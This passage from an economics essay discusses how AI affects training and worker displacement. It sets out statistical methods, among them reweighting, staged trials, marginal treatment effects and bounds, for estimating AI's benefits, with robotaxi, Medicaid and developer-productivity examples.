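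Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when training will continue despite AI. AI makes beginners' work less valuable, but it can also make a trained expert more valuable, which gives trainer and trainee more to share. They combine the two effects in one ratio, the value of a trained worker using AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. When the ratio is above $e$, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter and may stop altogether.

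Suppose AI alone does $40,000 of work a year and a trained lawyer using it does $120,000. The ratio is 3, so training is safe. If better AI raises the figures to $60,000 and $150,000, the ratio falls to 2.5 and training is at risk, even though the lawyer produces more. The threshold comes from the model's mathematics, not from data, and Garicano and Rayo have since redefined the ratio to compare the trained worker with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

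*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) finds that growth can slow even if every beginner still finds a job. In Ide's model, beginners learn by working beside an expert and end up exactly as skilled as that expert. When AI takes over some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts hire fewer beginners. The rest go to weaker experts, learn less, and later become weaker teachers.

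The best experts have no reason to prevent this. Beginners would gladly pay to work with them, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill. At most they can offer to work for almost nothing, and AI makes that offer worth less.

If AI takes over a fraction $d$ of beginners' tasks, output after $t$ periods, relative to output without the change, is

$$\left(\frac{m}{h}\right)^{\Delta} \times (1-d)^{-(1-\theta)} \times (1-d)^{\theta t}$$

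Here $m/h$ is how productive the machine is compared with a beginner, $\Delta$ is the amount of work automated, and $\theta$ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. The first two terms are immediate gains, and the last is a loss that grows with time. In Ide's illustration, the machine is twice as productive as a beginner and automates 29% of beginners' tasks. Output immediately rises by 68%. That gain shrinks to 41% after one period, which is about ten years, and to 19% after two. It is gone by the third, and after four periods output is 16% lower than it would have been without automation.

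These numbers illustrate the model and aren't forecasts for any country. They probably exaggerate the danger, because learning from experts is the only source of growth in the model. Growth speeds up instead if AI lets the best experts run more projects and so take on more beginners in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on hiring fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced beginners went.

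AI can also teach. In the customer-support study, an AI assistant let new agents perform as well as colleagues with months more experience. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models what happens if AI helps juniors learn faster. Suppose a firm has to replace ten senior staff each year. If a fifth of its juniors become ready for promotion each year, it needs 50 juniors. If AI doubles that rate, it needs only 25, so a fall in junior hiring would not be a sign of a coming shortage of experts.

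In the same model, if AI only makes staff more productive, firms stop hiring juniors for a while and later run short of seniors. Juniors looking for work during the freeze lose out, while those who come after them benefit from the shortage, so part of the damage is a transfer from one age group to the next.

It is uncertain whether AI speeds up learning, because people can do well with an assistant without learning. Friebel and colleagues cite a study in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it and worse in exams without it. The harm from losing experts also depends on how much expert work AI can do by the time today's beginners would have become experts. For most professions nobody knows either of these things, so precise forecasts of the harm from lost training deserve little trust.

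### A worked sum for younger and older workers

The table uses Levy Yeyati's data on displaced Americans to compare two age groups. It shows the gain and the losses if AI does a worker's job for half the wage, for every $100 the worker would have earned in that job before turning 67. Future pay is discounted at 4% a year.

| | Aged 20 to 34 | Aged 55 to 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's saving | $50.0 | $50.0 |
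| Lower pay in the next job | −$5.0 | −$26.0 |
| Time between jobs | −$3.4 | −$9.7 |
| People who stop working for good | −$1.6 | −$5.7 |
| Net benefit | $40.0 | $8.6 |

The younger workers who find new jobs earn 5% less than before, and the older ones 26% less. The calculation assumes these pay cuts last. Younger workers take about nine months to find a new job and older ones about 11, but the older ones lose a larger share of their remaining earnings during the search because they have fewer working years left. About 4% of the younger group and 18% of the older group stop working, and the table values their free time at 58% of the pay they could have earned.

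Displacement cancels a fifth of the gain for the younger group and more than four-fifths for the older one. If AI saved only a quarter of the wage, replacing younger workers would still bring a net benefit of $15, but replacing older workers would bring a net loss of about $16. If crowded retraining programmes tripled the waiting time, the workers' losses would rise to about $17 for the younger group and $61 for the older one, even if no more of them gave up. Replacing older workers would then bring a net loss even at the original saving.

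The same calculation for displaced workers of all ages gives an average loss of about $16. Using that average would overstate the measured losses from AI if it mostly displaces the young, as it seems to have done so far. But the table leaves out lost training, which mainly affects young workers. If missing the start of a career lowered their pay by another 10% for good, their losses would double to $20. The table also leaves out poorer health and the pay rises people would have had if they had kept their jobs, since it compares their pay only with what they earned before.

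The ethical weight given to workers' losses matters far more for the older group. Replacing younger workers still has a net benefit unless a dollar they lose counts for more than five dollars gained by others. For older workers, the net benefit disappears once a dollar they lose counts for about $1.21 gained by others.

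## How can benefits be estimated without assuming that the average is replaced?

Young and old workers lose such different amounts when they are displaced that one average loss fits neither group. The simplest remedy, which statisticians call reweighting, is to calculate the gain for each type of work separately, then weight each result by that type's share of the work AI is replacing. Other methods don't require sorting the work into types, but they need experiments or much more data.

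### Reweighting

An analyst needs to know how well people do each type of work, how well the AI does it, and what share of the replaced work that type makes up. Suppose an analyst in the invented country can tell professional drivers from private motorists, but can't tell which motorists are dangerous.

| Who drove before | Share of all miles | Share of replaced miles | Crashes avoided per million miles |
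|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 20% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Private motorists | 80% | 50% | 3.4 |

Weighting by all miles gives the average-based estimate of 2.8. Weighting by replaced miles gives 1.9.

The reweighted figure still assumes that the motorists who switch are average motorists. Dangerous drivers cover an eighth of all private miles. If they cover a quarter of the private miles that robotaxis replace, perhaps because people book a robotaxi when they plan to drink, the true gain is 2.6. The crude average is then more accurate than the reweighted figure, because it includes too few professionals and too few dangerous drivers, and the two errors nearly cancel. Waymo's matching by place and hour is a form of reweighting and has the same limitation.

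Reweighting can fail badly with real data. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. People who gained insurance through the lottery went to emergency rooms more often. Yet when Massachusetts expanded insurance in 2006, emergency visits fell or stayed the same.

In *Reconciling Seemingly Contradictory Results from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, Kowalski (2018) tried to predict the Massachusetts result from the Oregon data. She divided the Oregon participants into eight groups by age, sex and whether they spoke English, then weighted the groups to match the people who gained insurance in Massachusetts. This method predicted an increase of 0.23 visits per person in Massachusetts, but visits there fell.

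Age, sex and language were the wrong characteristics to use because the effect of insurance depended on health. Insurance reduced emergency visits among people who had made none before the lottery and increased them among people who had made at least four. Past visits explained why some groups responded differently from others, but the Massachusetts data didn't include them. For drivers, the closest equivalent is probably a record of crashes and drink-driving convictions, which a robotaxi company doesn't normally have for its passengers.

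### Asking people what they would have done

To learn which work AI has replaced, an analyst can ask its users. A robotaxi app could ask a sample of passengers whether they would otherwise have driven, called an Uber, taken a bus or stayed at home.

People seem to answer some hypothetical questions better than others. *Can Business Owners form Accurate Counterfactuals?* describes a survey of entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. The losers were fairly accurate about how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, but they greatly overestimated how much it would have helped the firm grow. Their accuracy may be partly luck, because winning raised the chance of running a firm almost as far as it could go. Still, asking passengers how they would have travelled is probably safer than asking workers how many hours AI saves them.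 *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an early 2025 trial in which the developers' tasks took about 20% longer with AI.

Passengers may answer even simple questions dishonestly, and few will admit that they would have driven drunk. Suppose that in the invented country, professionals would have driven half the replaced miles, ordinary motorists 45% and dangerous drivers 5%. The true gain is 1.8 crashes avoided per million miles. If dangerous drivers admit to only 1% of all replaced miles and the other 4% are counted as ordinary motorists' miles, the survey estimate is 1.4, about a quarter too low.

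Analysts can avoid dishonest answers by observing behaviour, but they often see only part of it. YipitData's receipts showed that Waymo's customers took more rides in total, but not how they would otherwise have made the extra trips. If an outage shut down a robotaxi service for a day, a researcher could learn more by counting how many regular customers called an Uber instead. But customers who had sold their cars because of robotaxis couldn't go back to driving that day, so the researcher would underestimate how much private driving the service had replaced.

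### Staged and randomised introduction

An analyst who compares whole places doesn't need to know who was replaced. Suppose a country admits robotaxis to half its cities this year and the other half next year. This year's difference in total crashes between the two groups would include the effects of new trips and empty cars, as well as crashes that injure pedestrians. This method requires crash counts for every city and launch dates unrelated to existing crash trends.

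It also needs a large fleet. If people in a city drive 10 billion miles a year and have 3.8 crashes per million miles, the city has 38,000 crashes a year. If robotaxis drive 50 million of those miles and avoid 2.8 crashes per million, they prevent 140 crashes, fewer than the 200 or so by which the city's total would typically vary by chance.

Researchers have used staged launches to study ride-hailing with human drivers, with contradictory results. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2023) found that the arrival of ride-hailing in American cities was associated with more driving, congestion and new car registrations. Traffic deaths rose by about 3%, among pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. The effects were larger in cities where more people had used public transport or shared cars, which suggests that ride-hailing replaced some of those safer trips. Comparing Uber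 drivers with average drivers would not have revealed these effects.

Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis used Uber's own monthly records of rides in each neighbourhood and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimate that ride-hailing cut traffic deaths by 5.4% where it operates, with most of the reduction at night and at weekends, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023). They value the lives saved at $6.8 billion a year, while Barrios and colleagues put the cost of lives lost at between $5.3 billion and $13.2 billion.

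Launch dates may be a poor measure of how much people use ride-hailing. In *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and Davis report that whether Uber was available explains less than 3% of the variation in its use between neighbourhoods. Their own estimates based on launch dates were inconsistent and statistically insignificant. Measuring actual rides seems better, although neighbourhoods where ride-hailing grew fast may have differed in other ways. A study of robotaxis should likewise record how many miles they drive in each district, not only the date they arrived.

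Random assignment removes the bias from choosing favourable places to use AI, provided people accept their assignment. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the trial of software developers that Rogelberg describes. Developers listed their upcoming tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Estimated time per task was 18% lower with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% lower for new recruits, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

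By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 60% on three tasks in ten and by 10% on the rest, and every task takes equally long without AI. The average saving is 25%, but a trial that leaves out those three tasks would find only 10%. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

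A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to correct for this by reweighting the tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the speedup rises from about 6% to 20%. But reweighting cannot add tasks that nobody submitted. METR is considering other designs, such as setting the tasks itself or running shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but the keenest users of AI would be even less likely to take part.

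Even when everyone accepts the draw, the result applies only to people whose behaviour the draw changed. In Oregon, 41% of lottery winners enrolled in Medicaid, but so did 15% of losers, some of whom had qualified all along. The lottery therefore changed the insurance of about 26% of entrants, and its result may not hold for the 59% who wouldn't enrol even if they won. A staged launch has the same limit because it measures the gain only in the places that went first, and gains at Allcott's early sites predicted those at later sites poorly.

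### Tracing the gain as adoption spreads

*Marginal Interventional Effects* (Zhou and Opacic, 2022) notes that most policies change what only a few people do, so evaluating them requires something closer to the marginal effect than the average. *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Heckman and Vytlacil, 2005) shows how to estimate the marginal effect at different stages of adoption.

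Imagine all the work in a line, from the piece most ready to switch to AI, at position 0, to the least ready, at position 1. The marginal treatment effect, $\text{MTE}(u)$, is the average gain at position $u$. If a policy raises adoption from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the gain per unit of work switched is

$$\frac{\text{change in average outcome}}{\text{change in share switched}} = \frac{1}{p_1-p_0}\int_{p_0}^{p_1}\text{MTE}(u)\,du$$

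Economists call this the policy-relevant treatment effect, which is the average height of the marginal-effect curve over the stretch of the line that the policy moves. Heckman and Vytlacil's general version also covers policies that affect some people's chance of switching more than others'.

To trace the curve, an analyst needs something that affects the outcome only by changing adoption. Suppose the invented country gives its cities robotaxi subsidies of different sizes at random, and professionals switch first.

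| Robotaxis' share of miles | Crashes per million miles, all vehicles | Gain per million miles switched since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.75 | |
| 20% | 3.70 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.10 | 2.0 |

Between the last two rows, the crash rate falls by 0.6 while robotaxis' share rises by 0.3, so each million miles switched avoids two crashes. But no subsidy raises the share above 50%, so the data don't cover the dangerous drivers who would switch last. Extending a straight line through the two gains would give 6.5 crashes avoided per million miles for the final tenth of miles, half the true figure of 13.

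Kowalski used this method to explain the difference between Oregon and Massachusetts. The table shows emergency visits per person in Oregon over about 19 months. She calculated the figures marked with asterisks by assuming that visits change in a straight line from the people most ready to enrol to those least ready.

| Oregon lottery entrants | Share | Visits if insured | Visits if uninsured | Effect of insurance |
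|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol even if they lose | 15% | 1.89 | 1.35* | +0.54* |
| Enrol only if they win | 26% | 1.45 | 1.19 | +0.27 |
| Don't enrol even if they win | 59% | 0.55* | 0.85 | −0.29* |

The lottery by itself gives an effect of +0.27. Averaged over all three groups, the effect is about zero.

In Massachusetts, the share of people with insurance rose from 89% to 94%, so the newly insured were among the last to enroll. For them, Kowalski's line predicts 0.57 fewer visits over 19 months, or 0.36 a year. An earlier study of Massachusetts had found a fall of between 0.67 and 1.28 a year. The predicted fall is too small, but reweighting wrongly predicted a rise.

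The statistical evidence for this explanation is weak. The −0.29 has a standard error of 0.45, and the Oregon data don't rule out an effect that is the same for everyone. The explanation also requires extending the line far beyond the 41% of winners who enrolled. Health data give it some support. Without insurance, 55% of the people who would enrol only if they won the Oregon lottery described their health as fair or poor, compared with 34% of those who didn't enrol even when they won. In Massachusetts, the figure for the newly insured was 21%, close to what we would expect from extending the Oregon pattern that far.

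The marginal effect also depends on how a policy expands adoption. Carneiro and colleagues' 1.5% return to college is for a policy that raises everyone's chance of attending by the same proportion, which brings in more of the students who gain least. The return was 8.7% when everyone's chance rose by the same number of percentage points, and 8.0% for a small tuition cut of the same amount for everyone. These estimates have standard errors of four to six points, so the differences could be due to chance. Still, the same reasoning applies to robotaxis, where a discount on late-night rides would probably replace different drivers than a permit to serve the airport would.

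The method assumes that a policy changes who switches but not what they gain by switching. Heckman and Vytlacil also assume there are no effects through the wider economy, such as lower wages when many people switch at once. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A curve estimated from 2024's robotaxis may not apply to 2027's, and each dangerous driver who switches makes the roads safer for everyone else. *Unobserved Heterogeneous Spillover Effects in Instrumental Variable Models* (2025) extends the method to include effects on other people, but an analyst then has to measure what happens to those people.

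### Bounds

An analyst can sometimes settle a decision without knowing which work AI will replace, by calculating the gain in the best and worst cases. Suppose a city in the invented country is considering a robotaxi fleet that would drive a tenth of all miles. The city judges the extra congestion to be as bad as 0.3 crashes per million miles. The robotaxis would avoid 0.5 crashes per million miles if they replaced only the safest drivers, and 13 if they replaced only the most dangerous. Both figures exceed 0.3, so the city should approve the fleet.

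Now suppose that up to a fifth of the robotaxis' miles could be new trips. In the worst case, the gain falls to 0.2 crashes prevented per million miles, which is too small to outweigh the congestion, so the decision depends on facts the city doesn't have. If a survey showed that at least 30% of the robotaxis' miles would replace miles driven in private cars, the worst case would rise to 0.65, and the city could approve the fleet without knowing the true gain.

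Bounds are often too wide to settle a question. Carneiro and colleagues estimated an average return of 6.7% for each year of college, but only by assuming that the unmeasured differences between people followed a bell curve. Without that assumption, they could only place the return between 4.1% and 10.4%, and even this required assuming that hourly wages ranged from $1 to $100. That range would settle whether a year of college was worthwhile on average if the required return were 3%, but not if it were 7%.

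Extra assumptions can narrow the range. *Sharp Bounds on Treatment Effects for Policy Evaluation* (Han and Yang, 2020) presents a way to calculate the narrowest range that the data and a chosen set of assumptions allow. An analyst could add the assumptions one at a time and see which one settles the decision. If the answer depends on an assumption that nobody can check, saying so is better than publishing a single figure.

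### The case for averages

An analyst can often calculate an average-based estimate from two published figures, and a reader can check it quickly. The other methods need more data and leave more room for error. They also make it easier for an analyst to reach a preferred answer, because choosing among types of work or curve shapes is easier than changing a published national average.

The average is also exactly right when adoption is unrelated to gains. Heckman and Vytlacil show that the average effect, the effect on the treated and the marginal effect are then equal.

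As adoption nears completion, the true gain per replaced mile approaches the average whatever order the work switches in, but this can take a long time. If professional drivers in the invented country switch first and dangerous drivers last, the gain per million replaced miles is only 1.7 when 90% of miles have switched. It reaches 2.7 at 99%, close to the average of 2.8.

For this to happen, the AI has to do the last of the work as well as the analyst assumed, and people have to keep behaving as they did before. If cheap robotaxis led people to travel 40% farther, there would be 1.4 crashes instead of 1.0 for every million miles that people used to drive, and full adoption would avoid 2.4 crashes instead of 2.8.

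### What a benefit estimate should report

- The decision it is meant to inform, and whether that depends on the gain so far, the gain from the next step or the gain from full adoption.
- How much work the AI did, including empty miles and failed attempts, and the dates and versions of the AI that it covers.
- What counts as a crash, an error or a finished task, with the same definition for people and AI.
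- The mix of replaced work, the share of the AI's work that is new, and how the analyst found out.
- Human and AI performance on each type of work, as well as the averages.
- The costs to displaced workers and bystanders, or a clear statement that the figure leaves them out.
- The average-based estimate next to the adjusted one, with the best and worst cases and whether either would change the decision.
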